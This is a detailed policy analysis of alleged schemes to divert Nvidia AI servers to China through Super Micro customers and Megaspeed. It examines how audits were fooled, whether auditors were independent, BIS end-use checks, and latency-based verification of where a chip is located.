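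The false leases, if they existed, suggest that someone at Super Micro had asked, with good reason, where all the servers would go. Grunewald writes that $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. If "a few hundred" means 300, one little-known company was buying enough hardware to take up a third of the country's capacity.

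Super Micro could have made a rough version of this calculation from its own sales records. At $281,000 and 10 kilowatts per server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers, which draw 89 megawatts before cooling. The result would not have proved diversion, since Company-1 might have planned to use data centres in several countries or to install the servers over several years. But either plan should have involved specific buildings, whose owners and electricity suppliers could have confirmed it without relying on Company-1's papers.

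In May 2025, BIS published guidance that lists doubtful data-centre capacity as a red flag, so Super Micro had official notice of this warning sign about three months before its August audit. The guidance came out near the end of the weeks when the $510 million worth of servers allegedly left for China.

### Super Micro's August 2025 audit

For the August 2025 audit, the conspirators allegedly staged replica servers in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The Department of Justice says they used thousands of non-working copies during the scheme, at places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. They had allegedly already shipped the real servers to China.

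One auditor allegedly did not look at the equipment. Prosecutors say he was off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun took photographs and videos of the staged servers for him (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, 2026). Scannell does not say whether this happened at the August audit or another one.

An honest auditor could have exposed these replicas by having someone switch on a few of them. But a better test doesn't help if the auditor accepts photographs from the people he is auditing.

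The warehouse also called for an explanation, because servers earn nothing in storage and AI chips lose value as newer ones come out. Company-1 could have had an innocent reason to store some of its purchases, such as a late power connection, but an auditor who saw thousands of servers in storage could have asked when and where they would start running.

The Department of Justice did not say in its announcement what Super Micro's auditors concluded, but the replicas probably did not expose the scheme. If the audit had caught the fraud, Super Micro would have had good reason to say so. Instead, it has called itself a victim and blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The conspirators also allegedly reused some of the replicas four months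 later, which they would have been unlikely to do if the first audit had uncovered the fraud.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 the Commerce Department was due to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that a buyer still has the goods. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas in a Company-1 warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and packed the replicas into Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

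The Department of Justice calls this "an attempt to pass" the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that an inspector came and did not see the real servers because they were already in China. Neither account establishes that the inspector believed the replicas were real. Investigators may have suspected the scheme before the visit, and the department did not say when they obtained the camera footage.

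The announcement also leaves open what exposed the scheme. An FBI official credited the bureau's own investigation but did not say what started it. Two dates suggest that the December inspection was not the beginning:

- Singapore's government says it told U.S. authorities on July 7, 2025 that Super Micro was giving only "limited cooperation" to its inquiries, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*. Super Micro says it has responded to every request from Singapore.
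- Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 8, 2026 that the investigation behind the latest charges had been going on for more than a year.

Neither date shows what U.S. officials knew about Company-1. But by July 2025 they had at least heard a complaint about Super Micro from a government in the region, a month before the company's own audit.

Prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026, about ten months after the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. Nvidia responded by calling the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective", according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. That may fairly describe the arrests, but if the allegations are true, the checks did not keep the servers out of China.

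In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. The defendants include two former employees of Super Micro's Taiwan business and a former Nvidia employee. According to Gerut, they allegedly cleared the servers for shipment with forged records of data-centre inspections. Forging inspection records is a much cheaper way to defeat an inspection because it requires no warehouse or replicas, though a phone call to the data centre might expose it. Seventy-four of the servers reached China, and customs intercepted the other 56.

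### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, formerly called 7Road International, grew out of a Chinese gaming business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned AI GPUs*. It quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. From 2023 through November 2025, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion.

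Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) links to a Fortune report in which Huang says Nvidia did this because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. If that is what happened, Nvidia did what BIS's guidance recommends when a buyer will not resolve a red flag.

In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the U.S. government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000, or 37 percent. Even a small random sample would almost certainly have revealed a gap this large, but explaining it is much harder.

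Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Huang has gone further, saying Nvidia "counted every one". This is plausible, since a company with thousands of servers may keep some at sites that an auditor does not visit first. Nvidia's staff have also probably seen more of Megaspeed's hardware than its critics have.

But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses, and "substantially all" could exclude many chips. Two percent of Megaspeed's imports, for example, would be 2,720 chips, worth about $92 million at the average import cost of about $34,000 per chip. Nvidia could also have counted the same servers twice if it visited different sites weeks apart and did not compare serial numbers. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a list of the sites, with the visit dates and serial numbers,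 would rule it out.

Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told U.S. officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. This conflict is serious but has several possible explanations. An operator might have rented space to another company without knowing that the servers inside were Megaspeed's, or Megaspeed might have moved its servers after Nvidia's visit. Nvidia might also have given officials a wrong name or counted servers that belonged to someone else. The operators' statements cast doubt on Nvidia's count but do not establish that anyone smuggled the chips.

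Even if Nvidia did find everything, Megaspeed would have to explain why so many chips were in warehouses, since a cloud company makes money by renting out working chips. At eight chips per server, the 50,000 chips missing from the first count would fill 6,250 servers, worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price. Tom's Hardware reports that U.S. officials had noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Servers in storage would account for some of that mismatch without any smuggling.

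Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", has procedures for complying with U.S. export controls and is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia is also re-examining its own compliance. The Straits Times reports that in early December 2026 Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the U.S. financial markets regulator, that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures.

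### The February 2025 hold and the Japanese company

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case in a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao conspired with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments.

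The indictment also describes a check that worked. Around late February 2025, Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed, so Super Micro's staff were not supposed to do business with the company. The fullest account of what allegedly happened next is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Inquisitr wrote it with AI tools from the Justice Department's announcement and news reports, so its details need more caution than those in the indictment.

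According to Inquisitr, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly tried to get around the hold by asking Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips. Inquisitr does not say whether Super Micro filled the order.

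Super Micro said in November 2026 that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been" a customer, and in December that it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. The statements are compatible, because a seller can block a company that tried to buy but never did. They also fit what Sun allegedly told Liaw. But they do not rule out that Megaspeed got Super Micro servers through somebody else, which is what Liaw was allegedly trying to arrange.

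A hold on one company's name works much like an Entity List entry, and a buyer can evade either by ordering under another name. A Japanese company is a convenient choice because it looks like a low-risk customer. Japan is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out in its November 2026 rule, so that rule would have required a licence for the order only if the Japanese company had a Chinese parent.

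Super Micro might still have caught the order by checking who was paying for it. According to prosecutors, the funds for Megaspeed's servers came from Shao, whose company has links to the Chinese military. Bank records could have revealed this even if the Japanese company had a real office, staff and Japanese owners. The size of the order was another clue, especially if the Japanese company was a new customer and had no obvious use for 1,000 AI servers. Liaw, a member of Super Micro's board, allegedly already knew who the real buyer was. If he did not tell the compliance staff, they had to find out for themselves.

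Nvidia added Megaspeed to its no-sell list at least three months after Super Micro's hold. There is no public evidence that Super Micro had warned Nvidia, or that Nvidia had asked. The alleged scheme also continued after the listing. According to the indictment as quoted by Inquisitr, Liaw texted Shao in July 2025 that Super Micro was starting to accept orders for Nvidia servers, and urged him to "quickly order 256 servers".

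### Was Megaspeed a front?

Megaspeed had a real business installing Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Even in the first count, Nvidia found tens of thousands of its chips, which a shell company could not have shown.

Other facts are more consistent with Megaspeed being a front. Grunewald writes that when New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of its directors were in China. That is a very small head-office staff for a company that has bought $4.6 billion of hardware, although data-centre operators can run servers for a customer and Megaspeed may have had staff elsewhere. Alibaba's reported loan raises the separate possibility that Megaspeed was buying chips for a Chinese company that controlled them.

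Prosecutors say that Megaspeed claims to be a lawful cloud company but "also facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to KSL's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the purchases described in the new charges, however, Megaspeed was allegedly one of the hidden buyers rather than the front. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes Blanche as saying that Shao used his own companies "as a front to conceal" that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

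The public evidence best supports calling Megaspeed a working cloud company that prosecutors accuse of also helping to divert chips. If it bought chips in its own name and forwarded them to China, it was a pass-through buyer for those chips, but nobody has publicly established that it did so. A company with both lawful and unlawful business is especially hard for a seller to assess, because it can show an auditor real servers, customers and contracts even if some of its other servers are in China.

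Nvidia's count may not rule out the diversion alleged in the indictment, because Nvidia compared the chips it found with those that Megaspeed was known to have imported. If Shao's companies or a Japanese company secretly ordered servers for Megaspeed, those servers would not have been among the known imports. Nvidia could therefore have found substantially all of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips even if Megaspeed helped to divert others, as prosecutors allege. Huang testified that smuggling was hard for Nvidia to control because chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer" (quoted by Oreskovic). An order through a Japanese company would fit that description, but Super Micro was much closer to the sale than Nvidia was, and one of Super Micro's directors allegedly arranged it.

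### Why the checks failed

The table sorts the possible causes in the two cases. Most of the entries for Company-1 are allegations.

| Cause | Company-1 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived auditors | Replicas and false leases | No public evidence of replicas; Nvidia stands by its count |
| Insiders | Liaw and Chang allegedly got holds lifted and Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor | Liaw allegedly sought servers for Megaspeed despite the hold |
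| Missing records | No known confirmation from electricity suppliers or landlords | No published count by site; secret orders in other companies' names would not appear |
| Warnings that did not stop sales | Orders too large for local data-centre capacity | Imports too large for its disclosed data centres |

If the allegations are true, insiders were the most important cause of the audit's failure in the Company-1 case. The replicas and false leases were meant to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, but Liaw and Chang also allegedly tried to influence the staff's decisions directly. A better audit would have been harder to deceive, but it would not have removed the people who were allegedly helping the buyer pass it.

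Super Micro says its internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It dismissed several employees afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation into $2.5 billion China AI chip smuggling*. The dismissals do not establish that those employees took part, since a company can fire people for carelessness. But together with the charges against two former employees in Taiwan, they make it harder to attribute the problem to only three people.

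Missing records matter more in Megaspeed's case. Nvidia, Megaspeed and the two data-centre operators have given accounts that outsiders cannot reconcile. A dated list of serial numbers for each site would settle much of the disagreement, but not whether Megaspeed received servers under other names. Investigators would need payment records and messages like those quoted in the indictment to establish that, and a seller's auditor would not normally see them.

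Super Micro and Nvidia acted on some of the warnings. Super Micro's staff responded to Company-1's growing orders with holds and audits, and they blocked Megaspeed altogether. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed, but only after it had bought a very large number of chips. Nvidia had earlier made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, which Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. He finds it puzzling that Megaspeed received this status so quickly.

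Comparing the buyers' orders with their data-centre capacity would have raised questions about both buyers before most of the servers shipped. The check is inexpensive and uses figures the seller already has. It would also work even if a buyer put replicas in a warehouse to fool an auditor, because it doesn't depend on a physical inspection. At Super Micro, though, it would have worked only if the person making the comparison could refuse a sale that Liaw, a co-founder and board member, wanted.

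## Whether auditors are independent of the sale

An auditor is independent if it neither gains from the sale nor depends on the party it is auditing. The auditors in the Super Micro case worked for Super Micro, which had sold the servers, and prosecutors allege that Chang, one of its managers, arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

An auditor's independence is separate from competence, which here means the ability to tell a working server from a replica. A former Nvidia engineer who still owns Nvidia shares might spot a replica but have a reason to keep quiet, while an accountant with no ties to the industry might miss it and honestly report that every box had the right label.

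| Who checks the buyer | Who pays | Tie to the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker's compliance staff | Server maker | Their employer profits from it |
| Chipmaker's staff | Chipmaker | Their employer's chips are in the servers |
| Outside firm that the seller hires | Seller | It may lose a client if it blocks too many sales |
| Outside firm that the buyer hires | Buyer | It may lose a client if it reports a violation |
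| Outside firm that a regulator assigns | A common fund | None, unless it has other business with the buyer or seller |
| Government inspectors | Taxpayers | None |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends that lead auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on the other services an auditor can sell, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and audited companies. The proposal would still let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors. A chip audit could similarly have the former Nvidia engineer test servers but not decide the audit's conclusions.

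### Do profits weaken sellers' audits?

A seller loses revenue when its auditor rejects a customer. Critics of audits by sellers therefore expect the seller to choose lenient auditors or overrule strict ones. This would happen only if people who want the sale can influence the audit and the profit seems worth the risk of getting caught.

If the allegations are true, people who wanted the sale influenced Super Micro's checks. Liaw was a director and senior vice president of business development, according to Super Micro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), so finding customers was part of his job. In August, Super Micro (2026) said that it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and that its compliance staff had acted in good faith. Critics would predict this pattern, but it is the company's own account.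 Super Micro did not say whether bonuses or sales targets had played a part.

The risk of getting caught is harder to judge. Suppose a seller makes a 10 percent profit, or $10 million, on a $100 million order. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the order, or $200 million, so the sale would lose money on average if the chance of that fine were above 5 percent. Many sellers may think the chance is lower, because sellers deceived by a buyer often face no penalty. A salesperson may also earn a commission immediately, while the company pays any fine years later.

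A company can suffer in other ways. Super Micro has received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

Sellers do sometimes give up revenue. Analog Devices, an American chip company, set up a team to look for suspicious resales, and it blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 fiscal year. Super Micro's staff blocked Megaspeed. Auditors can also oppose the company that pays them. The accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's financial auditor in 2024 after raising concerns about management's integrity, according to the National Law Review.

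An audit can also fail because the buyer deceived an honest seller. In early 2025, Singapore police arrested several people accused of misleading the suppliers of Dell and Super Micro servers about who would use the servers. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. The alleged lies might have deceived an independent auditor too.

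### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. The trial covered 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

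For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common fund. The fee averaged 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the second team's.

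Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The changes reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives, since they were presumably just as competent at one plant as at another.

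Gujarat's old system required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, let it strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards did little good while the plants chose and paid the auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce each other, and that higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by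 companies probably had more business at stake.

### Would the same changes work for chips?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other industries. The auditors in Gujarat could measure the pollution but reported something else. Independence would help with a chip auditor who accepts the buyer's hospitality and never looks at the servers, but not with an honest one who examines a replica and believes it is real. A second team would also be fooled unless it used a better test.

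Bribery is also a bigger danger with chips. The fee in the trial was roughly $900, and a mid-sized factory could gain only a limited amount from a false report. A smuggler with 1,000 servers worth $281 million could offer an auditor many times the roughly $3,000 that a chip inspection might cost. Chip audits might therefore need more repeat visits than the Gujarat audits did, or heavier penalties for auditors who lie.

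The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. BIS cannot do that to a data centre in Malaysia, though it can try to stop the owner from getting more American chips. That threat gives a cloud company that wants to keep growing a good reason to cooperate, but matters much less to a shell company that has already received its only order.

Even so, the trial is evidence that professional standards are not enough to keep auditors honest. The Gujarat auditors had technical qualifications and could lose their certification, yet more than a quarter of their readings falsely showed compliance.

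### How sellers came to check buyers

The U.S. government has increasingly relied on companies to police their own customers. In September 2024, for example, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called for yearly distributor audits in its report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*. The recommendation mostly concerned chips other than AI chips, but the subcommittee said the same measures would help with controls on China's AI industry.

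The subcommittee examined four companies and found that none audited the export controls of all its distributors every year. Intel and Texas Instruments did no routine audits of this kind. In July 2023, someone sent Texas Instruments the names of products allegedly on their way to Russia, with photographs of the boxes. The company blocked the customer involved but did not audit its largest distributor, which had supplied that customer.

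The official who called distributor audits "scripted" worked for AMD, another of the four companies. The subcommittee took the remark as a sign that AMD could do more audits. But more audits would not make the auditor independent, because a manufacturer earns money from what its distributors sell.

The subcommittee pointed to banks as a better model. Banks also profit from their customers, but the law requires them to report suspicious transactions to the government. In 2013 two federal agencies each imposed a $37.5 million penalty on TD Bank for failing to do so promptly. The comparison suggests that self-policing can work despite a conflict of interest if companies must report what they find and face heavy fines when they don't. But the subcommittee did not measure how much money laundering the banks' checks prevent.

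In December 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its products were reaching China. Nvidia then asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to The Edge Malaysia. All three companies had profited from the sales they were checking.

Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had so far evaded Super Micro's inspections. Some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers containing Nvidia chips. Because all five had evaded inspection, their accounts don't show how many others Super Micro caught. But the accounts were a public warning about copied serial numbers eight months before Super Micro's August 2025 audit.

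When the Justice Department announced a new corporate enforcement policy in March 2026, it said companies and their employees were "at the forefront" of protecting national security. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *From Compliance Department to Counterintelligence Function* (2026), read this as giving companies much more responsibility for detecting and reporting violations.

### Super Micro's investigations and reforms

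Super Micro's board has investigated the company twice since 2024. The first, led by director Susie Giordano, followed EY's resignation. Giordano reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. According to Gerut, court records indicate that the alleged smuggling was going on at the time.

Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one in ten of the company's sales had been part of the scheme, a random sample of 11 would have included none of those sales about 31 percent of the time. Even if the sample did include one, the false end-user documents might have looked convincing. The investigation could have missed the scheme even if Giordano was independent.

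Two directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, led the second investigation with help from an outside law firm and forensic accountants. Liu joined the board in 2019 and Angel in March 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so both were directors during at least part of the alleged scheme. Nobody has accused either of taking part, but they were investigating a company they had helped oversee. The investigation cleared current senior managers. Super Micro also said it had not "directly sold" controlled products to "known" restricted parties, which would be true even if a pass-through buyer had forwarded every server to China.

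Super Micro has changed its compliance department since the March 2026 indictment. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) announced Deanna Luna's promotion to acting chief compliance officer and promised "more rigorous oversight" of exports. In April, Super Micro said its general counsel, Yitai Hu, was leading a review of its trade compliance, and that Luna would now report to Hu. The independent directors later recommended further changes, all of which the board adopted, but the company has not published them.

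Reporting to the general counsel puts some distance between Luna, the compliance chief, and the sales staff. But the general counsel is part of management, and Super Micro has not said whether Luna can refuse a sale that the chief executive or a director wants. The board has ignored advice before. The 2024 investigation recommended replacing the chief financial officer, David Weigand, "immediately", and he was still in the job 20 months later.

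### Auditors accredited by BIS

Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose that companies importing certain goods, such as AI chips, be required to hire an audit firm accredited by BIS, so that sellers no longer control the audits. The firm would draw up a plan for checking the chips, get BIS to approve it, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could make such audits a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers who use an approved auditor. Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system exists yet.

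BIS has previously required outside audits as a punishment. According to the National Law Review, a 2013 settlement required a company to hire an unaffiliated auditor and send BIS the results within 15 months or risk losing its export privileges for a year. Aarne and Grunewald would require audits before anyone had found a violation.

Aarne and Grunewald's proposal removes the seller's conflict of interest but creates another, because the buyer would hire the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. Smugglers would look for the most lenient auditor, and auditors might compete for business by being lenient. BIS could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its plan, but Gujarat's regulator also had powers over dishonest auditors. The proposal would also let manufacturers apply for accreditation, alongside large accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS. If a chip or server maker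 could audit its own customers, the seller's conflict of interest would return.

An auditor that carried out its plan but was fooled by replicas would apparently face no penalty. Auditors would have a stronger reason to inspect carefully if they were liable for every diversion they missed, but few firms would accept that risk on a $281 million order if they were paid only a few thousand dollars per inspection.

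BIS could instead copy the Gujarat trial by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a fund that importers pay into, and having a second firm repeat some inspections. Repeating 20 percent of them would raise the estimated yearly cost from $2.5 million to about $3 million per million chips, which is still a tiny fraction of the chips' price.

The cost would be a greater burden for small buyers. A $3,000 inspection is about 1 percent of the price of a $281,000 server, and a small company might need several. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would also need 6 to 14 staff to run the system.

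Access to foreign data centres could be a bigger obstacle. A licence condition can require the buyer to admit auditors, but it cannot override local law or protect the auditors from pressure. Carlson and Huneke point out that China limits how far its citizens, even those abroad, can help enforce other countries' rules. They also cite the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's view that outside audits may not be a credible source of information about forced labour in Xinjiang, a region of western China. Auditors can work much more easily in Malaysia, but they might still depend on Chinese staff to explain a company's records.

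Over time, auditors could also become too close to the industry. A large accounting firm might earn far more from advising a chip company than from inspecting its customers, which is a good reason to limit the other services that auditors can sell. If only a few firms are accredited, BIS might also hesitate to revoke one's accreditation because too few would remain to do the inspections.

### Has self-policing failed?

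Nvidia said of the Super Micro case that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". But Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies called the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing" in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), published the day after prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Burnham was judging the company's checks and also called the case a major success for federal law enforcement. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, described Nvidia as tightening the existing checks that summer, which suggests it was not satisfied with them.

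Burnham's verdict is fair for Super Micro's handling of Company-1 if the allegations hold up in court. It is too sweeping for the whole industry, because refused orders usually go unnoticed, while successful smuggling leads to indictments and headlines. The supplier that turned down English's $170 million order policed itself, as did Super Micro when it blocked Megaspeed.

Burnham wants Congress to give BIS more money and pass stronger due diligence laws. Under those laws, the people investigating a customer would still work for the seller. At Super Micro, such a law would have helped only if Liaw and Chang had been unable to get compliance holds lifted.

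## Government inspections and chip location checks

Two kinds of check can be made without relying on the company that sold the chips. A U.S. official can visit the buyer, as BIS officials already do, or a server can send the chip a signal and use the reply time to work out how far away the chip is. No rule yet requires the electronic check, though in December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill that could lead to one.

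### How an end-use check works

In an end-use check, a U.S. official visits a foreign buyer. Officials carry out pre-license checks before shipment to see whether the buyer is real and suitable, and post-shipment verifications afterwards to see whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as it said it would.

BIS usually orders a pre-license check because something in a license application looks doubtful. Its analysts choose post-shipment visits by searching license and export records for risky deliveries. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to U.S. embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. The officer asks to see the goods, compares them with the export papers, and asks the staff how they use them.

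These officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the buyer's consent and often the host government's. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. A government can delay a visit it dislikes, so in October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would move to put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to the buyer harder. After another 60 days, BIS would move to put the buyer on the Entity List.

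### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered every kind of controlled good, and BIS does not say how many involved AI chips.

Even if all of them had, the number would still have been small. Grunewald and Aarne propose random inspections that would require about 840 visits a year for every million AI chips, almost half of BIS's total. ChinaTalk proposes 5,000 inspections a year, nearly three times that total.

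Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-license checks. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had left, when a visit can reveal a diversion but probably can't reverse it. BIS had few chances to make pre-license checks on AI chips because, until November 2026, most sales to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand involved no license application.

Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. BIS had around a dozen such officers in 2024, and only one covered Southeast Asia. If the number was similar in fiscal 2025, each officer averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, often in several countries.

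An officer with that workload may lack the time or knowledge to test a server. GAO warned in 2004 that officials making post-shipment visits often lacked the technical training to judge whether a buyer was obeying its licence conditions. That finding is old, but smugglers still seem to count on inspectors not looking closely. In the Super Micro case, the indicted conspirators allegedly prepared relabelled replicas for Commerce Department inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that buyers send the names and credentials of everyone who will meet the inspectors in advance, so the inspectors can check those details on arrival.

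### Is money the main constraint?

Congress gave BIS about $191 million in fiscal 2024, the same in 2025 and about $235 million in 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, nearly twice the 2026 figure. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in summer 2026, treated that money as uncertain and thought even the full amount would leave BIS short of resources.

In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until May 2025, said most field offices have 10 to 12 agents covering several states. An agent may be handling 30 cases at once, he said, though not always as the lead investigator. With that workload, complicated cases take years. Dunlap suggested that some lawmakers may think agents are much better equipped than the agents themselves sometimes feel.

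Others put more of the blame on old data systems. Avellar and Grunewald attribute BIS's difficulties mainly to outdated technology and the small budget, and Dunlap also wanted better software and data analysis. The two explanations overlap because software costs money, but they lead to different spending.

Better targeting could help BIS reach more smugglers than a larger travel budget would. In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 buyers are smugglers, and BIS can visit 100 buyers. Visits chosen at random would reach one smuggler on average, and doubling the number of visits would raise that to two. If better data narrowed the search to 200 buyers, including eight of the smugglers, 100 random visits within that group would reach four on average.

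BIS lacks much of the data needed for such targeting. Its export filings cover only shipments leaving the United States, and new software cannot make up for the missing records. The November 2026 licence requirement will fill some of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest an online platform where exporters would upload licences, invoices and shipping papers, which AI language models could check for inconsistencies.

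BIS could also have moved visits from other goods to AI chips without new money. In July 2025, Dunlap called semiconductor cases "obviously the highest priority" for BIS, but the remark was about investigations. Without a breakdown of the 1,840 checks, nobody outside BIS can tell whether its visits gave semiconductors the same priority.

Data probably limit BIS's choice of whom to visit more than money does, but money is probably the tighter limit on the investigations that follow. An agent may need two years to investigate a suspicious shipment that a computer found in a second. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he would use a larger budget to hire hundreds of enforcement agents and overseas officers, and engineers who could help agents determine whether an export had needed a licence. Agents usually have to ask another division in Washington for that determination.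 BIS says a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff is under way in 2026.

### How a chip's reply limits its distance

Location verification uses technology to check where a chip is without sending an inspector. GPS is poorly suited to this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and that a smuggler could fake them.

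The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce.
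5. The server calculates the farthest the chip could be, given that no signal travels faster than light.

The signal has to go both ways, so the distance is at most half of what light could cover in the time:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), it is at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China, the island province of Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be in mainland China.

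| Reply time to a server in Kuala Lumpur | Farthest the chip could be | Could it be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | Yes |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Yes |

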